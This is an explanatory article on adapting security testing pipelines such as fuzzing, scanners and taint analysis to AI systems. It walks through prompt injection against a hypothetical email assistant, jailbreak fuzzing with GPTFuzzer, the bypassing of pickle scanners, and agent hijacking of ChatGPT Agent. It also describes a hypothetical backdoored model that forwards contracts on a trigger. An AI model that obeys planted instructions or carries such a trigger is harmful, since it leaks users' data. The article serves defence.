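# Using cybersecurity testing tools and pipelines to evaluate and improve AI systems

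## How security testing pipelines work, and the dispute over applying them to AI

Security testing is the search for ways an attacker could make a computer program misbehave. Security teams now automate much of this search with a pipeline, a chain of tools that generates inputs for a program, detects the ones that make it fail, sorts and reports the failures, and checks each new version before release. AI developers have begun to run similar pipelines against language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use the results to judge whether a model is fit for release and to train better ones.

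Specialists disagree about how much of the security testing pipeline still works when applied to AI. Some security officials regard AI evaluation as a branch of software testing, while others think that language models violate the assumptions behind software tests. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the pipeline works on ordinary software.

### From crash to release gate

A library that opens image files contains a parser, code that reads a file's bytes and works out the picture's width, height and colours. If the parser reserves memory according to the size in the file's header, then copies in however many pixels the file contains, a header that understates the image's size can make it write past the end of the reserved memory. An attacker who controls the data written there may be able to take over the machine.

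A fuzzer can find this flaw even if no one suspects it exists. Fuzzing is automated testing that generates many altered inputs and keeps those that trigger new behavior or cause a failure. The developer supplies a few valid images as starting inputs, or seeds, and writes a short function that passes any string of bytes to the parser. That function is part of the harness, the software that feeds inputs to the system under test, records the system's behavior and scores the result.

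*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, describes the fuzzing loop. The fuzzer copies an input from its pool, changes the copy, perhaps by flipping a single bit, and runs the program on it. It records coverage, meaning which parts of the code the input reached. If the run produces an error, the fuzzer reports the error and the input. If the run produces no error but reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the changed copy to the pool, where it can be changed again. After enough rounds, the pool contains files unlike any ordinary photo, and some of them reach code deep in the parser.

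All this depends on recognising an error when one occurs. A write that goes a few bytes too far often has no visible effect, so developers build the program with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program when it touches one. Testers use the term "oracle" for any rule or program that decides whether a run failed. The memory checker is an unusually convenient oracle because writing outside the reserved memory is wrong in every program, so it needs no description of a correct image.

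A weekend of fuzzing might leave four hundred crashing files, most of them caused by the same few faults. Triage sorts these failures by cause, duplication and severity. One tool merges the duplicates, typically by comparing where in the code each crash happened. Another removes pieces of a crashing file while checking that it still crashes the parser, which can shrink a two-megabyte photograph to perhaps forty bytes. Bisection then reruns the small file on older versions of the library, halving the range of versions each time, to find the change that introduced the fault. The fix may be three lines of code that compare the header with the amount of data before copying anything. The forty-byte file is kept as a regression test, which runs after every change to check whether the old failure has returned. An automatic rule called a release gate blocks any version that fails the test.

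Google runs such a chain at scale with ClusterFuzz, a framework that Google (2019) described as automating the whole path from detecting a bug to closing the bug report. ClusterFuzz also runs OSS-Fuzz, a service for widely used open-source projects. In one example that Ding and Le Goues reproduce, ClusterFuzz reported an integer overflow (a number too large for the space that holds it) in binutils, a collection of programming tools, on the morning of 10 January 2020. The report included a file that triggered the fault and a two-day window in December in which the fault had entered the code. By the next morning ClusterFuzz had verified a fix. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had by May 2025 helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Repair is still the slow part and still depends on people, and 22% of the 23,907 bugs that Ding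 and Le Goues collected from 316 projects had no verified fix.

Findings come from scanners and static analysis as well as fuzzers. A scanner runs a stored library of known attacks or checks against a target, and static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. Many organisations also employ red teams, who test a system by acting as its attacker.

### The email assistant

Instead of a parser, the target could be an email assistant, in which a language model reads a user's incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies and can send messages. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with an extra line, in white letters on a white background, that tells the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. If the assistant complies, confidential data leaves the company, even though no memory error occurred and every component ran as its programmers wrote it. This is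 a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads and gets the model to follow them. A related term, jailbreak, covers inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse.

This failure looks so unlike a crash because of how language models generate text. From the text so far, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software around the model usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same malicious email can therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the oracle counts as successful.

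The probabilities come from billions of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings gradually, first so that the model predicts existing text and later so that it gives the kind of answers its developers want. None of the settings is a rule about contracts. A programmer can point to the line of code that copies the pixels in the image library, but not to one that determines when the assistant acts on the contents of an email.

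The assistant is also an agent, a language model that acts through tools over several steps. The model only produces text. When that text includes a tool request, such as a call to the send function with an address and a message, the surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. A single planted line can therefore lead the assistant to search the mailbox and then send a message, with nobody watching in between.

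### The case for treating AI as software

In November 2024, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued in *AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming should be treated as part of AI evaluation, and AI evaluation as part of software testing, which has more than four decades of experience to draw on. Their motive is partly to save money, since an organisation that takes this approach can extend its existing testing process instead of paying for a second one.

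They dispute several supposed differences between AI and other software. They cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s, to show that AI is not special because it can hurt people. They also argue that AI is not special in needing tests of reliability, since designers of automatic brakes, which must cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, already reason about probabilities and safety margins. Their boldest claim is that software, too, is "fundamentally probabilistic". They support it with race conditions (faults that appear only when operations happen in an unplanned order), Rice's theorem (a mathematical result about the limits of proof), and a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a few bytes of network traffic. They add that cryptography uses randomness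 on purpose. They grant that AI requires some adaptation, but not enough to justify a drastically different approach.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) takes a more qualified position, calling AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, the older practice of attacking an organisation's computers to improve their defence. Most AI products consist of a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever layer is weakest. Someone who wants a user's email may find it easier to steal a password than to write a prompt injection, and a team that tests only the model will miss that weakness. Cyber red teams also have agreed rules of engagement, explicit models of the attacker, procedures for disclosing flaws, and well-maintained tools, which AI red teams mostly lack. The cyber red teaming profession has already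 adapted to the internet and cloud services without starting over.

Sinha and colleagues use their group's earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming to show how differently the two communities work. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on scope beforehand, scanning the target, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. The first difference is almost true by definition, since a paper on AI red teaming will naturally attack an AI. The missing preparatory stages are stronger evidence of a divide, but these are research papers, and company teams may do more than anyone writes up.

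Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also complain that AI red teams concentrate on models and neglect what cybersecurity has learned. They think much of what passes for AI red teaming is structured testing that teams could automate. They want teams to track each issue, rank it, mitigate it and verify that the mitigation has not caused a new problem. But they would not let this pipeline replace red teaming as a whole, which for them includes asking, before anyone builds an assistant, whether it should exist and whom it might harm, questions a fuzzer can't answer.

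### The case for a difference in kind

Sinha and colleagues also describe the view they oppose, which holds that AI systems and software systems are fundamentally different, so each needs testers who concentrate on its own core problems. Its proponents call for new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. This summary was written by opponents of the view, who drew on several works, and someone could accept one part without the others. For example, they might want a separate disclosure centre for purely practical reasons.

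Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which lists failure modes particular to AI. Models fail in ways that people do not predict, and it is often difficult to find out why. The observation that attackers follow the easiest path is a much better argument, but it supports joint teams and does little to show whether a fuzzer or a regression test will work on a model.

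The technical case for treating AI differently comes from people who test and defend systems. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, published by the security firm NVISO in March 2026, lists the assumptions behind conventional tests: that a tester can define the right output for each input, that behaviour is deterministic, that the logic is mostly in the source code, and that security boundaries are explicit. A test of a discount function can require that an order of 100 yield a discount of 10. A summary of meeting notes can't be tested this way, because countless different summaries are acceptable. NVISO also describes a team that tested a chatbot against known jailbreaks and was satisfied with its coverage. Two days after launch, a user extracted the chatbot's confidential instructions with a variation missing from the test suite. NVISO gives no names, and conventional test suites also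 miss things, so the story illustrates the concern but does not show how large the problem is.

A sharper version of the dispute concerns the boundary between instructions and data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA's rough counterpart, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because language models lack this boundary. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because it receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

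His advice, however, is familiar security engineering. He recommends logging what the model does and restricting its tools with ordinary, deterministic code. He also endorses the principle that a model that reads text from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. Applied strictly, this would stop our assistant from sending mail freely after it had read a message from a stranger. That would be safe, but it would make the assistant much less useful.

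### Whether CISA's examples meet the objection

The Therac-25 is the most instructive of CISA's examples because Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed in detail how people found the fault. In March 1986 the machine gave a patient in Tyler, Texas, a massive overdose and displayed the message "Malfunction 54". The manufacturer's engineers ran tests for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put the machine back into service, and a second patient received an overdose three weeks after the first. Both men died. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found that the fault depended on typing speed. If the operator corrected the treatment mode and returned to the command line within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the correction appeared on the screen but part of the software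 never registered it. With practice the physicist could produce the malfunction at will. The manufacturer traced it to particular routines, and part of the repair was to move the point where the program cleared one variable.

The failure in Tyler looked random until somebody found the hidden condition behind it, which led to the faulty lines of code and a small repair. CISA is right that software can behave unpredictably, but this bug could be repaired because the software had the features that NVISO finds missing in a language model. A tester can reduce a model's randomness by holding its sampling settings constant, and so repeat a successful injection, but the assistant has no faulty lines to find.

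Evidence also shows that the conventional pipeline handles unrepeatable failures badly. Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of their bugs as flaky, meaning that the saved input did not reliably reproduce the failure, and 86% of these remained unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. The true share of flaky failures is probably higher, since ClusterFuzz usually ignores a failure it cannot reproduce unless it occurs very often. Some flaky failures may not be faults; for example, a program can time out because a resource was briefly unavailable. Still, the pipeline largely sets unrepeatable failures aside, and a tester of the email assistant cannot do that, because attacks on it normally work on some runs and not on others.

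CISA's remaining examples are weaker. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem holds for deterministic programs too, so it is no evidence that software is probabilistic. The NGINX flaw does show that a tiny change of input can have an enormous effect, but it was a memory error, the kind of fault that a checker can recognise and a patch can remove. Cryptographic programs draw random numbers, but a tester can still specify the correct result exactly, because decryption must return the original message. The brakes are the closest parallel, since nobody can list every road situation in advance. But a collision is easier to recognise than an improper email, which may look just like a proper one.

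The Therac-25 case supports CISA's conclusion better than CISA's own use of it does. Fixing the fault behind the Tyler accidents would not have made the machine safe, because a different software flaw caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. An older model, the Therac-20, also contained the Tyler error, but there it only blew fuses because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system and that there will always be another bug. The US Food and Drug Administration insisted on rigorous testing after every software change. Both lessons apply almost unchanged to the email assistant, where the equivalent of the Therac-20's circuits is ordinary code outside the model that blocks contracts from being sent to unknown addresses, whatever the model outputs.

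The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Spring and Bawa's claim is about strategy and operations, and they accept that the tools will differ. NVISO accepts that ordinary tests still work for the code around the model, such as login checks and request limits. The case for shared teams and a shared process is strong, and the opposing view does little to weaken it. Whether a given tool still works on a model is a separate technical question, and the answer may differ between parts of the pipeline.

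| Part of the pipeline | On the image parser | Question for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and conventional scanners | Examine the library's code and known weaknesses | How much of the assistant is ordinary code that these tools already cover? |
| Attack library or fuzzer | Alters bytes in valid images | Which changes to an email produce a new attack, and which only reword an old one? |
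| Oracle | Memory checker stops the program | What counts as a leak, and who or what decides? |
| Coverage | Code that the inputs reached | What is there to measure when the behaviour is not in the code? |
| Release gate | Blocks a version that crashes on a stored file | How many failures in how many runs should block a version? |
| Triage | Merges crashes at the same place in the code | When are two successful injections the same failure? |
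| Repair | A few changed lines | What can a developer change, and will the change hold against a reworded attack? |
| Feedback into training | No counterpart | What does a model learn when test results become its training signal? |
| Harness | A short function and a log | Can the agent under test interfere with the test itself? |

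## The parts of an AI system that ordinary security tools already test

Most of the email assistant is ordinary software. One program fetches the mail, another loads the model from a file, and a server passes text to the model and returns its output. More code turns that output into calls to the mailbox. Each piece can contain the kinds of flaws that security teams have been finding for decades, and their existing tools catch many of them with little or no adaptation. These tools examine files, version numbers, source code and settings. They don't send prompts to the model, so they can't show how the assistant will respond to a planted instruction.

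### Model files

A team that builds on an open model usually downloads it from a public site such as Hugging Face. The download consists mainly of weights, the numerical settings that training produced. Many models come as pickles, files in Python's own format for saving objects, and a pickle is a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Python restores the saved object by executing the file's instructions one at a time. Some instructions create numbers or lists. Others import a Python function by name and call it, which libraries use for legitimate purposes such as rebuilding an array. An attacker can instead name a function that runs shell commands, and the attacker's command then runs as soon as someone loads the model.

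A file scanner such as PickleScan reads a model file without executing it, lists the functions the file would import, and compares them with a list of dangerous ones to reach a verdict on the file. This is ordinary malware scanning, with the usual weaknesses. The list of dangerous functions is never complete, and the scanner can give the wrong verdict if it interprets the file differently from the program that loads it.

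JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways to bypass PickleScan, two of which worked because PickleScan and PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, read the same file differently. PyTorch recognises a file's type from its contents, while PickleScan relied on the file extension, so it sent a renamed pickle to the wrong parser, which returned an error and no warning. PickleScan also failed on archives with a wrong checksum, which PyTorch loads anyway. JFrog itself sells model scanning, but PickleScan's maintainers accepted the findings and fixed all three flaws in version 0.0.31, about two months after the report. JFrog also advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails, which would have stopped both of these bypasses.

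Other researchers have found many more gaps. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 routes by which software loads pickled models and reported that scanners missed 19 of them entirely. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun ran five tools on 3,000 malicious files and 3,000 benign ones.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
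| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of allowed functions, with data-flow analysis | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Refuses functions outside an allowed list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and records its system calls | 2,681 | 0 |

Pradhan and colleagues designed three types of attack to evade scanners and built each from just 20 payloads, so the 3,000 malicious files are not 3,000 independent tests. Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, which adds a list of allowed functions, flagged their examples of two of the three types. Still, the table shows why adding names to a list of forbidden functions is a poor long-term defence. Fickling's perfect detection is of little use because it also flags 94% of harmless files.

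Restricting the loader works better but inconveniences users. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's weights-only loader would reject at least one model in 15% of a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles. Some libraries therefore switch the protection off. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others during loading. It loaded 79.8% of 252 benign models and rejected all 84 malicious ones.

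The SafeTensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this problem by storing only the weight values, so the file has no way to call a function. But in March 2025 Kellas and colleagues still found pickles in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, often next to a SafeTensors copy of the same model.

No file format protects against harmful behavior trained into the weights. Someone could train a model to forward contracts whenever an email contains a certain phrase, then publish it as a SafeTensors file. A file scanner would correctly pass the file because loading it is safe.

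### Dependencies and inference servers

Most of the assistant's code comes from packages that its developers didn't write. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists each package and its version. A matching tool compares this inventory with public databases of known vulnerabilities, which give each flaw a CVE number and a range of affected versions, and then lists the packages to upgrade. PickleScan, the model scanner, is also a package. The three flaws that JFrog found in it have CVE numbers, so a matching tool can warn a company that still runs an old version.

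AI projects can also bring in packages through a model's page, which may ask users to install those named in an accompanying file. An inventory built only from the application's own records may omit these packages. The ShadowPickle attack that best evaded detection got past PyTorch's weights-only loader in 961 of 1,000 cases, but only if the victim had also installed a tampered package this way. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 such lists of required packages among the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text generation. Matching versions against a database won't catch a newly tampered package, because nobody has reported it yet. A team can reduce this risk by permitting only packages it has reviewed.

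The inventory should also include the inference server, the program that holds the model in memory and answers requests for text. In 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-32444) that they fixed in version 0.8.5. vLLM accepted pickled data over unprotected network connections when an optional component called Mooncake was switched on. Anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server, by the same mechanism that makes a pickled model file dangerous.

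A matching tool handles this case well because it needs only the version number. But it may also alert companies that never enabled Mooncake and so were never exposed. Someone must still check each server's configuration, as with any other networked software.

### Tracing an email through the code

Inventories cover known mistakes in other people's code. To find mistakes in the assistant's own code, developers can use taint analysis, a form of static analysis that follows untrusted data through a program's assignments and function calls. The developer or the tool marks certain values as untrusted, such as the body of an incoming email, and certain functions as dangerous, such as those that run a shell command. If an untrusted value can reach a dangerous function without passing through an adequate check, the analyser reports the path line by line.

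In the email assistant, the path begins where the program downloads a message. The program inserts the message into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, extracts a tool request from the output and passes the requested address to the send function. To trace the email along this path, the analyser must determine which inputs affect the result of each call. It can usually get this from a function's code or from a written summary of a library function, but it has neither for the model call. An email's effect on the output depends on the model's weights and the email's wording, and the analysis runs before any email arrives.

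*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two established analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, treat a model's output as opaque and do not mark it as untrusted. They therefore stop tracing the data at the model call and miss any danger beyond it. In the paper's example, an attacker sends a message containing a shell command to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The model turns the message into a tool request, and the program runs the command and leaks the machine's password file.

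The simplest fix is to treat everything the model writes as untrusted once it has read anything untrusted. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 353 pairs from 62 Python files, each consisting of an input to a model and a dangerous function. Human reviewers decided that an attacker who controlled the input could reach the function in 110 of the pairs. The rule found all 110 but also raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31%.

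The alternative, PRISM, uses three language models to label what the model under test did with each input in a sample run, such as copying, summarising or ignoring it. PRISM discards the inputs that had no effect and gives the rest to another language model, which examines only the surrounding code. The best version found 93.6% of the dangerous pairs with 72.5% precision. Only 30 pairs were labelled "ignored", so most of the improvement must have come from the closer reading of ordinary code. The reviewers also judged 4 of those 30 to be dangerous, since an assistant that ignores one newsletter may still obey another written by an attacker. The cautious rule is therefore the right one for the email assistant before release, and developers should try to reduce false alarms by examining the ordinary code more closely.

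A monitor that runs while the assistant is working has more information, because it has access to the actual email and output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the usual design of language model) carries information from one token to another. It proves that small changes to an input that receives no attention cannot affect the output, but that an input can receive very little attention and still decide the output, so no threshold is completely safe. Sightline therefore sets its threshold from labelled examples, so that it misses at most a chosen share of true flows on average. With that limit set at 1%, it removed 44% to 66% of false flows across four models.

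Xu and colleagues also replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary "untrusted" labels, and a rule that blocked consequential actions labelled "untrusted" stopped all 34 attack calls. That is encouraging, but a monitor that misses 5% of attacks would still stop all 34 about one time in six. The guarantee also assumes that new calls resemble the labelled examples, and attackers have an incentive to write emails that break this assumption.

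Commercial analysers have started by checking what goes into the model. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) describes an experimental check for prompt injection in Python code, added in February 2026. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a check for JavaScript and TypeScript that finds user-supplied values flowing into a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This check is useful, but it wouldn't catch our planted email, which reaches the model as ordinary text to read and does its damage through the model's output.

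*Agent Audit* (2026) describes an analyser that marks certain model outputs as untrusted and traces them, within a single function, to code that runs commands or database queries. It multiplies its confidence in a finding by 0.2 if the program applies a recognised safeguard. One of these safeguards only checks a value's type, so it would accept an attacker's address as well as a colleague's, because both are text. The right safeguard for a database query is well known, but the right one for the send function depends on whom the user meant to write to, which no analyser can determine from the code.

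### Tool connections

The send function may come from someone other than the assistant's developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools that other people provide. An MCP server for a calendar, for example, supplies a list of its tools, giving each one's name, description and expected parameters. The application puts this list in the text the model reads, so the model can request a tool by name.

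Checking these connections starts with the assistant's configuration, which lists the servers it uses, its access to each and the tools it can call. A script can compare the configuration with a written policy and flag problems such as a server that requires no login, or an access token that permits deleting mail when the assistant only needs to read and send it. Administrators audit cloud accounts in much the same way.

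A hostile MCP server can put instructions to the model in its tool descriptions. vuln.today's *CWE 1427*, a list of vulnerabilities of this type, includes one in OpenHuman, an AI agent application that copied tool names and descriptions from outside servers word for word into the model's context on every turn. Scanners for MCP servers look for such text. MCP-Scan, which the security company Invariant Labs released in 2025, retrieves the descriptions from each configured server and searches them for suspicious instructions. It also stores a fingerprint of each description so that it can report later changes. The fingerprint comparison is exact, but the search can miss malicious instructions because an attacker can reword them, a problem it shares with filters for incoming email.

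Some of the servers' own code also has familiar security flaws. A tool that pastes a file name into a shell command is open to command injection whether a person or a model chose the name. Developers can find this flaw with the same taint analysis as before, treating every parameter from the model as untrusted. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes also using the tool descriptions to discourage harmful calls. This might reduce bad requests, but the model may not follow a description, so the server still needs to validate what it receives.

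Even a perfect configuration can permit the attack on our assistant. The assistant needs permission to read mail, open contracts and send messages for its legitimate work, and an attack through a planted instruction requires no other permissions. A configuration check can flag this combination as risky, but it can't show whether the assistant will misuse it, because that depends on the model.

### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

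In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and separate from CISA, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and performs tasks for a user. The test showed what can happen when a weakness in the model is combined with a weakness in the software. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) is the primary account. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies for details.

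CAISI's team found two conventional vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, NIST's term for prompt injection against an agent. The combined attack bypassed the protections about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

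Testing the software alone had led to the reasonable but wrong conclusion that nobody could exploit the two flaws. Testing the model alone might have shown that it sometimes obeyed planted instructions, but not that this could let an attacker take over the whole session. A team that rated the findings separately could have given them all a low priority.

OpenAI has not described the two flaws, the number of attempts behind the 50% figure or the change it made. A fix within a day suggests that it changed ordinary code rather than the model, though this is an inference. If so, the fix, like the Therac-20's hardware circuits, prevented the harm but may have left the underlying fault in place. The model might still obey a planted instruction, and another conventional flaw could make that dangerous again. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has a 97% chance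 of succeeding at least once.

In June 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* identifies it as cross-site request forgery, a long-known web flaw in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser submit a request the user never intended. An employee who clicked such a link would launch an agent that followed the attacker's instructions. Townsend reported in *SecurityWeek* that the attacker sent these instructions in emails whose subject began with "TASK", and the agent emailed back the results. OpenAI fixed the flaw within days. A prompt injection test of the model could easily have missed it, because the agent was following its setup instructions.

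Two cases are too few to show how common such combinations are, but they suggest that a team testing the email assistant should run some attacks against the complete product, with its real logins, permissions and mail server. The team should also record conventional flaws that seem out of reach, because a hijacked agent may be able to reach them.

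## Generating test inputs: attack libraries and fuzzing

To find out whether the email assistant's model will follow planted instructions, a tester has to plant some and watch what the assistant does. These test inputs can come from a library of attacks that have worked before, or from a fuzzer that alters known attacks to find new ones. Both methods come from conventional security and need changes before they are useful for testing a language model.

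### How scanners divide the work

A scanner for language models takes an attack from some source, optionally transforms it, sends it to the system under test and scores the response. For the email assistant, the attack might be an instruction to forward a contract. The scanner might translate the instruction into another language, or encode it so that a simple filter won't recognise it. It would then place an email containing the instruction in a test mailbox and ask the assistant to summarise the day's mail. Finally, it would check whether the assistant called the send function with an outside address.

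Three widely used open-source tools arrange these jobs differently. The first, garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes its own attacks. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes it as using predefined sets of prompts to test a model for jailbreaks, bias, toxic language and invented facts. Programs called detectors score the responses. Because garak runs from the command line and needs little programming, it suits a first check of a new model or a comparison of two models on the same attacks.

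With Microsoft's PyRIT, the tester writes Python code that combines a target, converters (the transformations), scorers, and executors that run the attack. PyRIT can run attacks over several conversation turns, and it handles images and audio as well as text. This flexibility suits an unusual target, such as an assistant reached through a mailbox, but the tester has to know which attacks and converters to combine. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, call this requirement a barrier for many testers, though their company, Dreadnode, offers a competing tool.

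Developers describe their application in a configuration file, and Promptfoo generates attacks to fit that description and grades the results. The file makes tests easy to repeat, so Promptfoo suits teams that want to test their own product after every change.

Whichever tool a team chooses, connecting it to the target needs the most care. A scanner connected directly to the model sends its attack as a user message, which is a reasonable way to test for jailbreaks. But the attack on our assistant arrives in a stranger's email, and the leak happens in a tool call that may not appear in the reply, so a scanner that checks only the reply could miss it.

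These tools are also awkward to install side by side because they often need conflicting versions of the same packages. To solve this, Kaplan and colleagues on the AI red team at the data company Databricks built BlackIce, which packages 14 open-source tools in one container image. A container image is a ready-made software environment that runs on a laptop or in the cloud. They modelled BlackIce on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with the standard tools for conventional security testing preinstalled.

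BlackIce gives most tools their own isolated environments but puts programmable ones, such as PyRIT, in a shared environment where a tester's script can combine them. It also pins the version of every tool so that two teams can run the same test. Besides the three scanners, it includes the pickle scanner Fickling and tools for attacking older kinds of machine learning models. BlackIce saves much of the setup work but doesn't improve the attacks themselves. Kaplan and colleagues assessed its breadth by matching its features to published lists of threats, which doesn't show how many flaws it finds.

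### What a stored library misses

Signature-based antivirus software recognises a malicious file by a pattern taken from an earlier sample, so a new or slightly altered file can get past it until somebody adds another pattern. A stored attack library has a similar weakness because it tests a model only against attacks that somebody has already written down.

A small alteration can make a failed jailbreak work again. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a jailbreak that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next. Adding some text at the beginning made it work on both. A scanner that stored only the original jailbreak would have reported the problem as fixed in the newer version.

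A library's results also depend heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues collected 77 jailbreaks posted online and tried each with 100 harmful questions. The best jailbreak against ChatGPT succeeded on 99% of the questions, while the best against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, succeeded on only 20%, and 47 of the 77 failed on every question. The fuzzer that Yu and colleagues later built succeeded against the Llama model more than 90% of the time, so the library's poor results were not evidence that the model was fairly secure.

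Applications make the problem worse because each has its own purpose. Sauter's *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?* gives the example of a chatbot that only helps people find hotels. It might refuse 10,000 stored attacks because none mentions a trip. An attack inside a question about Miami hotels under $500 would have a better chance. Sauter works for Promptfoo and is promoting its ability to write such attacks, and she offers no measurements. She also uses "fuzzing" to mean running through a fixed list, as many web testers do, so her criticism doesn't apply to fuzzers that learn from results.

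A demonstration by two security researchers, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, supports her point about context. They showed that an attacker could post an issue in a public GitHub project asking for help in recognising the project's author (described in CrowdStrike's *Exposing the Blind Spots*). In the issue, the attacker told the model to gather information from all the author's projects, including private ones, and the model published what it found. The request reads like an ordinary chore, so a library of commands to ignore previous instructions would not contain anything like it.

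Stored attacks are still worth running because they take few resources to run and can catch an old failure that has returned. If one succeeds, the team has something to fix, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

### Fuzzing with sentences

Yu and colleagues' fuzzer, GPTFuzzer, adapts the conventional fuzzing loop to jailbreaks. They modelled it on AFL, a well-known fuzzer for ordinary programs.

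| Step | Conventional fuzzer on the image parser | GPTFuzzer on a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed pool | A few valid images | 77 jailbreaks written by people, each with a blank for a harmful question |
| Selection | Favours files likely to reach new code | Favours jailbreaks that have led to successes, with some allowance for neglected ones |
| Alteration | Changes bits and bytes | A second language model rewrites the text |
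| Execution | Runs the parser on the file | Sends the text, with a question filled in, to the model |
| Judging | Memory checker detects an error | A small trained classifier decides whether the model complied |
| Pool update | Keeps files that reached new code | Keeps only texts that succeeded |

The alteration step changes most when fuzzing is applied to language models. Flipping random bits in a sentence usually produces gibberish, which is unlikely to get a model to do anything. GPTFuzzer instead asks a second model, ChatGPT in the original experiments, to do one of five things: write a new text in the same style, combine two texts, add material at the beginning, shorten the text or rephrase it. The second model samples its words at random, so the same seed and instruction give a different result each time.

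For the email assistant, the seeds could be a few messages that each contain an instruction to forward a contract. The second model might turn an invoice reminder into a request from the legal department, or merge it with a meeting invitation, while keeping the goal of getting the contract forwarded.

Selection matters because attempts are expensive. A conventional fuzzer can often run thousands of files a second, while each attempt here requires a response from the model under test and usually another from the model that does the rewriting. One of GPTFuzzer's selection rules is a version of UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"), a standard method of choosing among options whose payoffs are uncertain. It gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

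score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds, and c is a constant the tester sets. The first term favours seeds that have worked. The second is a bonus for seeds the fuzzer has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that the fuzzer has completed 100 rounds with three seed emails, c is 0.5, and each success earns a reward of 1. The counts below are invented.

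| Seed email | Times chosen | Successes | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reminder | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meeting request | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
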